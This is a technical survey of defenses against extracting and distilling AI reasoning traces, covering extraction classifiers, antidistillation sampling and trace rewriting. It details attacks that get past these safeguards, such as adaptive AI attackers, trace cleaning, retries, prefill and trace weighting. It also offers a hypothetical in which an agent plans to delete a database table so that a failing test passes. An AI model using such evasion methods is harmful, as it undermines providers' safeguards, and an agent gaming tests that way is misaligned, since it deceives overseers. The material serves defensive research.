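Providers use classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories, to catch such requests. In February 2026 Anthropic had classifiers that looked for attempts to elicit reasoning for use as training data, but it was still developing safeguards within the API and the model. By October it had a two-stage classifier running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1. This classifier reportedly has a false positive rate below 0.1% and is approaching the level of protection provided by the safeguards against helping to develop biological weapons.

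Two-stage classifiers commonly use a cheap first check on all traffic and a more careful second check on whatever the first one flags. Some invented numbers show the benefit. Suppose the first stage flags 2% of legitimate requests and 99% of extraction attempts. The second stage then confirms 4% of the flagged legitimate requests and 95% of the flagged attempts. Together they block

0.02 × 0.04 = 0.08% of legitimate requests

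0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 94% of extraction attempts

and the expensive second check runs on only a small part of the traffic. Neither stage could reach 0.08% alone. The price is that an attempt gets through if either stage misses it.

OpenAI protects the reasoning trace at several points in each request. First, it trains the model to recognize and refuse questions that try to extract its reasoning, using past successful attacks as training data. The trained model must still answer ordinary requests for an explanation. For example, a user who asks why a proof works should get the argument, even though a good explanation may resemble part of the trace.

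A classifier then examines what the user sends, and another examines what the model writes. The second also covers the arguments the model writes for outside tools, such as the words of a search or the contents of a file. Reasoning could leak through these arguments even if the visible answer contains none, so OpenAI scans them before they return to the caller, as O'Shei notes. OpenAI's other safeguards, including account enforcement, work across many requests.

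These checks work well together because they fail in different ways. The input classifier may miss an unfamiliar request, but the output classifier can still recognize the leaked reasoning. A paraphrased trace is harder for the output classifier to detect because it may look like any other explanation. There is no sharp line between a detailed answer and a leaked trace, and a classifier that blocked everything resembling reasoning would make the model useless for teaching or mathematics.

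### How much reasoning still gets out

A classifier must also be judged by how much distillation it prevents, since one that never blocked anything would have a false positive rate of zero. Anthropic estimates that distillers now harvest around 90 to 99 percent less data, which it describes as "early evidence". Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower", which matches the percentage range.

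The range is wide enough that a distiller that used to collect a million traces would now collect between 10,000 and 100,000, which could be very different training sets. According to 日本時事新聞, the estimate covers extraction on Anthropic's own platform, so it is weak evidence about access to Claude through other companies' clouds. It also measures the volume of traces, not what students learn from them. Students often learn more from the first traces in a training set than from later ones, and when they do, a student with 90% fewer traces would lose less than 90% of the benefit.

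Any such estimate also depends on recognizing extraction. If some distillers have switched to methods that Anthropic doesn't notice, the measured fall is larger than the real one. Others may have moved to a different provider. Anthropic warns that attackers will turn to less protected models unless other companies adopt similar defenses.

OpenAI instead measured how often deliberate attacks succeed. It used six AI models as attackers, gave them only the information available to an outside user, and let them adapt to the target's behavior. 日本時事新聞 lists the average success rates.

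| Reasoning the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

This test is more demanding than replaying a fixed list of old attacks because the attackers can adapt. Reasoning about earlier questions, previously an easier target than reasoning about the current question, is now harder to attack. The improvement is about 270-fold for earlier questions and 25-fold for the current one.

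At a success rate of 0.2%, an attacker succeeds about once in 500 attempts. Distillation needs many traces, so this rate is less alarming than it would be if one success were enough to cause harm, as with instructions for a weapon. If each success gave one usable trace, collecting 100,000 traces would have taken about 185,000 attempts at 54.0% and would take 50 million at 0.2%. That many attempts would be expensive and hard to hide.

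An average over six attackers can hide a strong one, though. If five of the models never succeeded and the sixth succeeded 1.2% of the time, the average would still be 0.2%, and a real distiller would use the sixth. A patient human team might also do better than any of them. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the new safeguards, because GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra are different models. OpenAI has begun applying some of the improvements to the older model, which would allow a cleaner test.

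The companies' figures can't be used to rank their defenses because Anthropic counts tokens that real distillers obtained, while OpenAI counts successes in a laboratory. Both companies also measured their own products.

### Changed integrations and blocked requests

The binding rules create work for developers who edit conversations for legitimate reasons. Models can take in only a limited amount of text, and customers pay for all of it. Software that runs an agent for hours therefore often shortens the history, for example by summarizing old messages or cutting a long tool result down to the relevant lines. Even a system prompt that contains the current time could fail Anthropic's check, because it would change with every request.

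OpenAI's API handles such an edit by discarding the reasoning that came after the edited point. The request still works, but the model has to reason again. OpenAI warns developers that this increases token use, cost and waiting time, and may make answers worse. It recommends leaving the history alone and adding new material only at the end. Developers who need a shorter conversation can use OpenAI's compaction tool, which keeps later reasoning valid.

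By default, Anthropic's API returns an error. This is more disruptive at first because an application may stop working, but the developer learns about the problem at once. Developers can instead have the API drop the affected blocks and continue the request, and a setting makes it report which blocks it dropped. Anthropic applied the check on Fable 5.1 to new accounts, which spared many existing applications from a sudden failure but left part of its traffic unchecked. It still concedes that preserved thinking has forced some developers to update their integrations.

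At Anthropic's stated rate, the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand, but these errors are unlikely to be spread evenly across customers. A company that translates invoices will probably never be blocked. A teacher who wants every step of a solution, or a developer trying to find out why an agent made a mistake, writes requests that look much more like extraction, so the rate for such users could be far above average. OpenAI's November post gives no false positive rate, as 日本時事新聞 points out, so nobody outside the company can weigh the defense's low attack success rate against the number of legitimate requests it blocks.

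Anthropic also charges for some of the requests it blocks. It resumed this practice on September 24, 2026, for safeguards with a false positive rate below 0.1%, and it sets tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. The reason for charging becomes clear from the cost of one successful extraction. If blocked attempts are free, a distiller pays only for the attempt that works. If every attempt costs the same, the average cost is

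cost per success = price of one attempt / success rate

If, for illustration, each attempt is priced at 5 cents and 1 in 500 succeeds, a trace would cost 5 cents when failures are free and $25 when they are charged. A set of 100,000 traces would cost $5,000 with free failures and $2.5 million with charging. Charging for failures thus turns a low success rate into a financial barrier that grows as the classifier improves.

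Wrongful blocks cost an honest customer little. A customer who sends 10,000 requests at 5 cents each and has ten wrongly blocked loses 50 cents on a $500 bill. The interruption probably matters more than the money. Still, Anthropic acknowledges that charging for its own mistakes is a real cost to legitimate users, and says it charges for blocked requests only where mistakes are rare. It also presents the policy as expensive for itself, because it has given up revenue by turning distillers away.

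### Paying for reasoning that nobody outside can read

Customers pay for reasoning tokens whether or not they see them. Anthropic bills these tokens as output and counts them towards the maximum reply length that the customer sets. If a model writes 9,500 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, 95% of the output charge is for text that the customer can read only in summary or not at all. The customer can't check whether the reasoning was useful or repetitive. A long hidden trace can also leave too few tokens for the answer.

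O'Shei objects that customers need this text to supervise agents. He concedes that a trace is not a completely reliable record of what a model is doing, but argues that it often contains the first sign of trouble. Suppose a company tells an agent to repair a failing test without touching the customer database. The trace might include a plan to delete a table so that the test passes, while a summary might mention only that the agent "considered several ways to fix the test". A monitoring program with access to the full trace could stop the agent before it deleted anything, but if the company had only the summary, it might not find out until afterwards.

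OpenAI replies that a distilled model may acquire the teacher's skill at finding software vulnerabilities without the safeguards that make the teacher refuse dangerous requests. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI believes that enough traces of even authorized work would teach a distilled model skills well beyond the original tasks. Anthropic makes the same general argument about safeguards, with biology and cybersecurity as its main concerns. On this view, customers can't have full traces even for harmless work, because those traces are also good training material.

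The experiments support part of that argument, since students learned more from full traces under most of the reported conditions. They don't show how much oversight customers lose, and neither company's figures measure it. A useful test would give human reviewers or monitoring programs the same agent runs with full traces and with summaries, and compare how many harmful actions they caught in time. Providers can run monitors on the full traces themselves, but they don't know every rule a customer has given its staff and systems. More detailed summaries would help customers, but they would probably help students too, because students can imitate the same steps that let a reviewer check the reasoning.

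## Antidistillation sampling

Antidistillation sampling tries to make the reasoning trace poor training material while leaving it readable, whereas hiding the trace takes away text that honest customers can use. As the teacher model generates each token, the method shifts the choice towards tokens that would harm a model trained on them. Savani and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and several other research groups have since tested it.

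### The effect of one training step

The provider can't know which model a distiller will train, so it estimates the harm on a small model of its own, called the proxy. It also chooses a task to protect, such as school mathematics, and collects worked solutions. The proxy, with weights θ (theta), has a loss ℓ(θ) on these solutions, which is high when the proxy assigns them low probability.

Suppose the teacher might write token x next. A student that trains on this token adjusts its weights to make x more likely. One such step on the proxy changes its weights to

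θ′ = θ + η ∇log p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the proxy gives x after the text so far, and η (eta) is the size of the step. The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, a list with one number per weight that shows how fast a quantity rises as that weight rises. The effect of the step on the protected task is

Δ(x) = ℓ(θ′) − ℓ(θ)

If Δ(x) is positive, training on x makes the proxy worse at the task, so the provider wants the teacher to write x more often. If Δ(x) is negative, training on x would help a student.

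Calculating Δ(x) this way would be far too slow. At every position, each of the 100,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary would need its own training step and a new pass over all the worked solutions. Savani and colleagues avoid this by letting the step become very small. The change in the loss, divided by the size of the step, then approaches

Δ(x) / η → ∇ℓ(θ) · ∇log p(x)

The dot denotes an inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The first gradient doesn't depend on x, so the provider can calculate it once and store it.

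This example shows the arithmetic with an invented proxy that has two weights, though a real one has billions. The text so far is "To find the total, we", and ∇ℓ(θ) is (2, 1).

| Next token | ∇log p(x) | Inner product with (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| add | (−1, 1) | −2 + 1 = −1 |
| look | (0, 1) | 0 + 1 = +1 |
| need | (2, −4) | 4 − 4 = 0 |

Training on "add" would lower the loss and training on "look" would raise it. Training on "need" would make no difference.

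### Two runs of the proxy per token

The formula still requires a separate gradient for every candidate token. But the inner product is symmetric, so it also gives the rate at which log p(x) changes as the proxy's weights move in the direction ∇ℓ(θ). The provider can estimate this rate by moving the weights slightly in that direction and comparing the token's probabilities before and after.

It makes two copies of the proxy. One has moved a small distance ε along ∇ℓ(θ), which makes it slightly worse at the task, and the other has moved the same distance the opposite way, which makes it slightly better. The estimate is

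Δ̂(x) = [log p(x) in the worse copy − log p(x) in the better copy] / 2ε

In the example, suppose the original proxy gives "add" a probability of 40%. With ε at 0.01, the worse copy gives it 39.6% and the better copy 40.4%. The difference between their logarithms is −0.02, and dividing it by 0.02 gives −1, the same as the inner product.

The speedup is possible because a single forward pass (one run of a model over the text) gives the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary. Two forward passes of the proxy therefore give Δ̂ for all 100,000 candidates at once. The pseudocode published by Savani and colleagues differs slightly because it compares the worse copy with the unchanged proxy, but it also takes two passes. They also tried calculating the inner product exactly. The results were similar, but sampling was about eight times slower because the exact method couldn't use a standard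 fast implementation of the model.

### The adjusted sampling rule

The teacher then samples its next token with a probability proportional to

exp(log p_T(x) / τ + λ Δ̂(x))

where p_T(x) is the teacher's own probability, τ (tau) is the temperature, and λ (lambda) is the strength of the defense. When λ is zero, this is ordinary sampling. The paper calls Δ̂ a penalty, although a positive value makes a token more likely.

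In the example, suppose the teacher's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, λ is 0.5 and the temperature is 1. The method multiplies each probability by exp(0.5 × Δ̂), then divides the results by their sum, 0.959.

| Next token | Teacher's probability | Δ̂ | Before rescaling | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| add | 0.6 | −1 | 0.364 | 0.38 |
| look | 0.3 | +1 | 0.495 | 0.52 |
| need | 0.1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.10 |

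"Look" is now more likely than "add". Both were reasonable ways to continue, so a reader might not notice the change, and the teacher can still reach the right answer. A token with a tiny probability under the teacher usually stays unlikely, because even a large multiple of that probability is small.

The penalties depend on all the text so far, so the alteration changes with every token. This avoids the weakness of the nasty teacher, whose fixed alteration a distiller could learn to reverse. Several of the same researchers later used this gradient idea to embed a watermark.

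### What the original experiments found

Savani and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, as the teacher. The proxy was Qwen2.5-3B, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B, from a different developer. They tested on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects). They trained the student on the teacher's replies to 70% of the training questions and used worked solutions to the other 30% to compute ∇ℓ(θ).

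Antidistillation sampling was compared with raising the teacher's temperature, which also makes its replies less accurate. On MMLU, the ordinary teacher scored 72% and its student up to 52%. Raising the temperature until the teacher's accuracy fell by 4% left the student at about 52%. When antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy by the same amount, the student's accuracy fell to as low as 40%.

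On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling let the teacher keep 70% accuracy while the student fell below its own untrained level. With a higher sampling temperature alone, the teacher's accuracy had to drop to 20% before the student did as badly. The untrained level is the student's score before distillation with a few worked examples in its prompt, because base models score very poorly without them. A distiller whose student falls below that level would have got better results by prompting the untrained student well than by paying to distill.

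These are large effects on the student, but the teacher's losses matter too. None of the milder settings meets the illustrative margins used earlier, which allow the teacher to lose at most 2 points and require the student to lose at least 15. When the teacher's accuracy fell from 90% to 89%, within its margin, the student's fell from 65% to 56%, a loss of only 9 points. In an April 2025 talk on the work of Savani and colleagues, co-author Zico Kolter described a stronger setting for GSM8K that lowered the student's accuracy by 17 points, from 62% to about 45%, but brought the teacher's down to 80%. Kolter said that this was "not a practical approach yet".

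Savani and colleagues ran a control experiment to test whether the gradient mattered. They shuffled the penalties among the tokens and flipped their signs at random, which kept their typical size but removed their link to the gradient. The comparison gave evidence that the gradient has an effect that random noise of the same size doesn't. As intended, the student's loss fell on the altered traces during training, so it was learning to imitate them, while its loss on the held-out solutions rose.

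### Unknown students and the cost of the proxy

The defense is useful only if tokens that harm the proxy also harm whatever model the distiller trains. The main experiments support this, since the proxy and the student came from different families. Results were broadly similar when all three models were Qwen or all three were Llama. But the proxy and the student each had about 3 billion parameters, and the provider calculated its gradient on the same benchmark that the student was learning. A company selling a general model would have to choose which tasks to protect, and the experiments don't measure how well a gradient for mathematics, for example, protects programming.

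Changing the proxy can also reduce the teacher's accuracy. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the GSM8K experiment with a smaller proxy, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The teacher's accuracy fell to 21% at a strength λ that had left it at 82% with the original proxy. Roughly halving λ brought it back to 82%. A provider would therefore have to retune λ whenever it replaced the proxy, and probably whenever it updated the teacher.

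Savani and colleagues estimated that the proxy's two forward passes per token double the computation, because their proxy was about half the size of the teacher. Allouah and colleagues measured a larger increase in generation time, with replies taking 2.93 times as long as usual on GSM8K and 3.85 times as long on MATH. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), who propose a rival defense in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, also object to the proxy's memory use and to the difficulty of running the method on vLLM, widely used software for serving language models.

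A much smaller proxy would reduce the computation. With a 300-billion-parameter teacher, two passes of a 3-billion-parameter proxy would add only about 2% to the teacher's own computation. It is not known whether such a small proxy could predict what harms a 100-billion-parameter student. This matters because providers worry most about large students.

### Visible damage to the text

Real traces often look visibly altered, unlike the one in the three-token example. Savani and colleagues print several, and the damage grows with the strength of the defense. At a teacher accuracy of 82%, a trace about a girl saving for a wallet is mostly normal, but it calls her "Stingy Betty" and inserts the stray word "beverage" before a sentence. At 71%, a trace about a painter's sales opens by repeating the word "fiber" and states that the model's main role is to provide XML-RPC requests (a way for programs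 to call each other), then solves the problem correctly. At 28%, a trace about jaguars and beetles is mostly a jumble of English and Chinese fragments, but it still ends with the right answer.

Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of what customers lose. The test procedure can also raise the teacher's measured accuracy. After each trace, the evaluation adds the opening of a final answer and lets the model write 32 more tokens, so a trace that ends in endless repetition can still be marked correct. Customers would get this extra step only if the provider built it into the product.

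To measure readability directly, Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score traces from 1 to 5 on whether a reader could identify and check each step, ignoring length and style. Traces from antidistillation sampling got fewer high scores than traces from the undefended teacher on both GSM8K and MATH. A person also rated 30 of the traces without knowing their origin, and these scores mostly agreed with Claude's, differing by 0.4 points on average.

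The damage also shows a distiller that a defense is at work. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) argue that the method leaves artifacts because it disturbs the teacher's probabilities at every token, and that a distiller can use these artifacts to recognize altered traces, then filter them out or request new ones. Ngo and Chattopadhyay also found nonsensical tokens when they reproduced the method. Kolter conceded in the 2025 talk that filtering could probably get around the defense.

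### Cleaning the traces

Libon and colleagues tested how much of the protection would survive such countermeasures. They kept the original teacher, proxy, student, training procedure and 5,231 GSM8K prompts. They focused on five strengths of the defense at which the teacher's accuracy stayed at or above 70%, a threshold about 20 points below normal. Without countermeasures, the strongest of these settings lowered the student's accuracy by about 40%.

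Their first distiller had no more access than the one in the original experiments. It asked each question once, but deleted repeated passages from the replies before training. This alone recovered much of the lost accuracy and raised the student above its untrained level at all five strengths. The claim that the teacher could keep 70% accuracy while its traces made a student worse than no training would therefore depended on the distiller training on pages of repeated words without filtering them out.

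More careful cleaning worked better. When the distiller removed repetition and also deleted tokens that an outside language model had marked as meaningless, the student lost only about as much accuracy as the teacher did, which eliminated the defense's advantage. Having the student model rewrite the traces gave a similar result at these strengths. Dropping traces with wrong answers barely helped, and removing every token to which the student assigned low probability made things worse, perhaps because some of those tokens were needed for the reasoning.

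A provider could respond by making its alterations less conspicuous, but that would probably require a lower λ, which also harms the student less. The cleaning requires no extra calls to the teacher, and the provider can't observe it.

### Asking again

The next distiller retried a question up to twice if the first answer was wrong, and deleted repetition as before. When the query budget equaled the number of prompts, this made little difference, because each retry meant leaving another question unasked. With a larger budget, the distiller could retry without skipping questions.

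With twice as many calls as prompts, or about 10,500 calls, the student's accuracy almost fully recovered at the three weakest of the five strengths. It was close to that of a student trained on ordinary replies from a teacher whose temperature had been raised to match the defended teacher's accuracy. When Libon and colleagues made three and four times as many calls as prompts, the student generally continued to improve. At strengths well beyond the five, extra calls no longer helped much because even the retries rarely produced a clean trace, but the teacher was also too inaccurate to be of much use.

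Doubling the budget is a modest assumption, because it would be hard to design a rate limit that stopped a distiller at 5,231 calls but let an honest customer work normally.

### The matched-utility budget

To decide how many calls a test should allow, Libon and colleagues use the matched-utility budget described earlier, which gives the distiller as many calls per prompt as an honest customer needs to get a correct answer. A provider that wants to keep its customers has to permit their retries, and a distiller can then make just as many calls.

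If the teacher has a 70% chance of being right on every question, customers need an average of 1.43 calls per correct answer, or about 7,500 calls for 5,231 prompts. But questions differ in difficulty, which raises the average. Suppose the teacher is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 70%, but customers need an average of 1.05 calls for an easy question and 2.22 for a hard one. The overall average is then 1.64 calls, or about 8,600 in total.

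A question that the teacher can never answer would make the average number of calls infinite, so Libon and colleagues counted only prompts that the teacher solved within 16 attempts. These made up more than 90% of prompts at the five main strengths. Excluding the hardest prompts underestimates the budget, which favors the defense. At a much higher strength (λ = 0.182), the teacher solved only 67% of prompts within 16 attempts. Libon and colleagues gave no matched-utility result at that strength, but even the incomplete average implied more than four calls per prompt.

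With a matched-utility budget, the student recovered almost completely at the stronger of the five settings. The researchers estimated this recovery from their results at fixed budgets, without training new students. A provider that raises λ does more harm to a student trained on first replies, but also gives the distiller a larger budget for repairing its training set. The same retries had almost no effect on a student of the high-temperature teacher, whose replies were already good training material.

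The calculation assumes that someone can recognize a correct answer. GSM8K comes with an answer key, and a distiller can use only questions with known answers. Customers usually ask because they don't know the answer, and may accept a wrong one. Antidistillation sampling could then harm customers more than the distiller. For work without a clear right answer, such as an essay, neither customers nor distillers can easily decide when to retry, and the budget is hard to define.

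### When the user sets the start of the reply

Libon and colleagues then allowed prefill and started each reply with one ordinary English word. This raised the student's accuracy by about another 5 percentage points at every query budget. With the larger budgets and the matched-utility budget, the student recovered almost completely at all five strengths.

The teacher's certainty about its next token explains why one word can matter so much. In the earlier example, the teacher was undecided, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the penalties changed its first choice. The next example uses a teacher that is nearly certain.

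| Next token | Teacher's probability | Δ̂ | New probability at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| add | 0.98 | −1 | 0.952 |
| look | 0.015 | +1 | 0.040 |
| need | 0.005 | 0 | 0.008 |

When the teacher is given a sensible first word, the same penalties have little effect. The teacher has many reasonable options at the start of a reply, so the penalties can easily change its choice there. A strange first word then makes strange later words more likely, while a sensible one makes them less likely. To check this, Libon and colleagues measured the teacher's uncertainty throughout its replies. It was lower with the supplied word, and the defense changed the teacher's most likely token at fewer positions.

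A provider can remove prefill, as Anthropic did with its recent models, though DeepSeek still offers it. A distiller can still clean traces or ask again, and at the weaker settings these methods recovered most of the lost accuracy without prefill.

### Giving more weight to the useful traces

Allouah and colleagues found another weakness, which a distiller can exploit without extra calls or cleaning. Their distiller kept every trace but gave more weight in training to the traces that would help its student most. It estimated this by calculating how a training step on each trace would change the student's loss on held-out problems. This estimate is the same inner product that the provider uses, with the sign reversed. The distiller has an advantage because it can use the real student, while the provider has only a proxy.

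The table compares a student that treats all traces equally with one that weights them. It also includes Product-of-Experts, a defense from the same paper that takes less compute and needs no gradients. This method raises the teacher's probability for each token to the power 1 − γ, raises the proxy's to the power γ, and multiplies the two. This makes tokens rarer when the teacher assigns them a much higher probability than the proxy does. The theory is that these tokens carry what a student has yet to learn.

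| Benchmark and defense | Teacher | Student, equal weights | Student, weighted traces | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.93× |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.64× |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.85× |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.33× |

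On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the student's score by 23 points when the distiller weighted every trace equally, but by only 5 when it weighted them selectively. The teacher also lost 5 points, so against the selective distiller the defense hurt both models equally. Libon and colleagues found much the same result with careful cleaning. The MATH results show a similar pattern but vary more between training runs, and the student was weak there even without a defense. Product-of-Experts protected about as well against the selective distiller with less harm to the teacher, and its traces were easier to follow. However, it still slowed the teacher considerably and lowered the student's GSM8K score by only 7 points.

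Discarding whole traces that contained long repetitions or unexpected scripts raised the student's accuracy by under 3 points, much less than weighting did. This is consistent with Libon and colleagues' result, because they deleted only the repetition and kept the rest of the trace, which often still contains a good solution.

### After reinforcement learning

A distiller can also keep training the student after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling at several strengths, measured by how much accuracy the teacher lost relative to its normal score, and then trained the students further with reinforcement learning. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of math problems.

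| Student and training data | After distillation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, ordinary traces | 38.0% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, teacher down 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, teacher down 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, teacher down 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, no distillation | 24.3% | 40.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary traces | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, teacher down 10% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
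| Llama-3.2-3B, teacher down 30% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, no distillation | 12.1% | 24.3% |

The two milder settings no longer harmed the small Qwen student. But this is weak evidence against the defense, because reinforcement learning alone took the same student to 40.3% and ordinary traces added only 0.3 points, so a defense had almost no benefit to remove.

The Llama student is a better test, since training on ordinary traces raised its score after reinforcement learning by 3.6 points. The defense held, with students trained on the altered traces finishing 2 to 3 points below the student that skipped distillation. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the altered traces may have come from a worse teacher, and they did not test how much of the loss cleaning the traces would have recovered. They also found that, even before reinforcement learning, the defense did not noticeably harm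 this student until the settings were strong enough to reduce the teacher's accuracy by at least 10%, a loss they consider too large for a commercial model.

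## Rewriting and restyling what the teacher says

Antidistillation sampling damages a trace because it interferes with every token as the teacher generates it. Most other output perturbation methods change the trace after it is finished. The answer already exists by then, so the provider can leave it intact and alter only the reasoning. The difficulty is finding changes that impair a student's training more than they reduce the trace's usefulness to a reader.

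### Ordinary paraphrasing has little effect

The simplest approach is to have a second model reword every reply. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested rewording, deliberate errors and shortened replies, in nine settings altogether. The teacher was Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode switched off. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on replies to 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general conversation.

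Even when the paraphraser had the most freedom, the student scored 69.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 67.8% with no defense. Replacing 30% of the replies with plausible wrong ones lowered the student's rating for conversation from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, but did no clear harm in mathematics or programming. On a set of 164 programming problems, the student's score rose from 91.5% to 93.9%, a difference of four problems that chance could easily explain. A provider that used this defense would also give its customers wrong answers 30% of the time.

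Removing the reasoning and returning the bare answer was the only change that had a large effect. It cut the student's score on MATH-500 to 31.4% but didn't hurt its programming performance. A student can still learn from code without the reasoning, because the code itself contains most of the solution.

These results probably understate what a defense can do. Jiang's student was already a capable model, and a student that learns little from its teacher will seem unaffected by any defense. The student and teacher also came from the same model family. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that rewording alone protects a teacher, and Jiang advises providers to consider defenses beyond altering outputs, such as watermarks.

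### Rewriting traces so that they teach less

Ma and colleagues also used a second model to rewrite the teacher's traces, but they instructed it to make the traces worse for training students. Their first instruction was to write a trace that would be unhelpful for distillation and still end in the right answer. They found a better one by automatic search. A language model proposed instructions, and the researchers used each one to rewrite the solutions to 100 problems and trained three small proxy students on the results. They then gave the language model the measured harm from each instruction so it could propose new ones, and repeated this for five rounds. The winning instruction was to use dense technical language that a non-specialist would struggle to follow, with no mention of distillation.

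The table gives the accuracy of students trained on the ordinary traces, on traces rewritten with this instruction, and on final answers alone. The teacher was the same 7-billion-parameter model as in the antidistillation sampling experiments, and the rewriter was gpt-oss-120b.

| Benchmark and student | Ordinary traces | Rewritten traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
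| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| MATH, Llama-3.2-1B | 8.2% | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| MATH, Llama-3.2-3B | 15.4% | 8.2% | 6.8% |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.2% | 13.7% | 10.4% |

These students learned little more from the rewritten traces than from the answers alone. On GSM8K, the students' losses were far above the illustrative 15-point margin used earlier, while the teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.6%.

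That rise is misleading because the rewriter was about 17 times as large as the teacher and corrected its mistakes. A company that sells its best model has no better one to correct it. When the 7-billion-parameter teacher rewrote its own traces, its accuracy slipped to 88.1% and the Llama-3.2-3B student lost 27.5 points instead of 49.1. When gpt-oss-120b was both teacher and rewriter, its accuracy barely changed and the student lost 34.6 points. The defense therefore works without a better rewriter, but less strongly. A rewriter as large as the teacher would also roughly double the computation and delay the response, since it can't start until the teacher has finished.

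Studies disagree about how much rewriting harms the traces for readers. Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, another language model, rate the traces for coherence, naturalness and readability. The rewritten traces averaged 3.83 out of 5, against 4.01 for the originals. But one criterion was whether a knowledgeable person might have written the text, and the winning instruction is meant to confuse people who aren't knowledgeable. A teenager checking a homework problem would probably rate the rewritten traces lower. Allouah and colleagues found that trace rewriting can cause a significant loss of quality.

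The difficult vocabulary can't fully explain the effect. When Ma and colleagues told the teacher to write in this style from the start, students learned almost as well from its traces as from ordinary ones. Perhaps a teacher that is still solving the problem has to write out its working whatever the style, while a rewriter that already has the answer can blur or skip steps.

They also tried two countermeasures, rewording the traces with Parrot, a small paraphrasing tool from 2021, and giving more weight to the most informative steps. Both harmed the student further. Neither is a strong test of the defense, because a distiller today would use a capable language model to restore the traces.

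### Planting a secret association

The same procedure can also plant a mark that helps identify copies. The rewriter preserves the reasoning but inserts a statement such as "x137 = 666" into 10% of the traces. A student trained on the traces learns to complete "x137 =" with 666, which other models would be unlikely to do. The provider can then prompt a suspected copy with "x137 =" and check whether it answers 666, which requires only ordinary access to the model.

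Ma and colleagues ran 100 trials for each number of queries. They measured false positive rates on students that had not trained on marked traces.

| Student | Detected with 5 queries | Detected with 20 queries | False positives with 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55% | 99% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 100% | 0% |

A well-known statistical watermark, which makes the teacher favor a secret set of words, was not detected in either Llama student. Detection was hard in this test because statistical evidence builds up over many tokens, and 20 replies contain relatively few.

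The low false positive rates are encouraging but imprecise. If the true rate were 3%, 100 trials would still have about a 5% chance of producing no false positives. The trials also varied the prompts rather than the models, so they don't measure how often an unrelated company's model would match, though a coincidental match seems very unlikely with a string as arbitrary as "x137 = 666".

The mark survived paraphrasing, a filter that deleted the three tokens on each side of every equals sign, and a method designed to remove statistical watermarks. All three attacks made the students worse at mathematics. But the researchers assumed that the distiller didn't know what the mark was. Anyone who searches the data for repeated phrases would easily notice an undefined x137 in one trace in ten, and customers see it too. A more natural mark, which gave the name of the model's teacher as "Canada Goose",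 was also reliable.

### Removing self-talk and putting conclusions first

A less drastic approach is to make changes that affect a student model but make no difference to a human reader. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called PART that makes two such changes. It removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait", and it puts each intermediate conclusion before the steps that support it.

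The argument for the first change concerns the size of the corrections a student receives in training. When the teacher's text contains token y, the squared size of the correction to the student's logits is

Σᵢ qᵢ² + 1 − 2q_y

where qᵢ is the student's probability for token i and q_y is its probability for the token the teacher wrote. Suppose the student gives "Canberra" 84.4%, "Sydney" 11.4% and "Melbourne" 4.2%. If the teacher wrote "Canberra", the result is 0.04. If it wrote "Melbourne", the result is 1.64, about 42 times as large. Surprising tokens thus dominate training. Ding and colleagues found that students kept giving self-talk unusually low probabilities throughout training, so these words caused large corrections although they contain almost no reasoning.

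The second change puts the answer before the steps that lead to it. An ordinary trace for 37 × 48 multiplies 37 by 50, subtracts 74 and gets 1776. PART would state 1776 first and then show the steps. People are used to reading mathematics in this order, since a theorem often comes before its proof. But a student model that imitates the order must produce 1776 before it has done the arithmetic.

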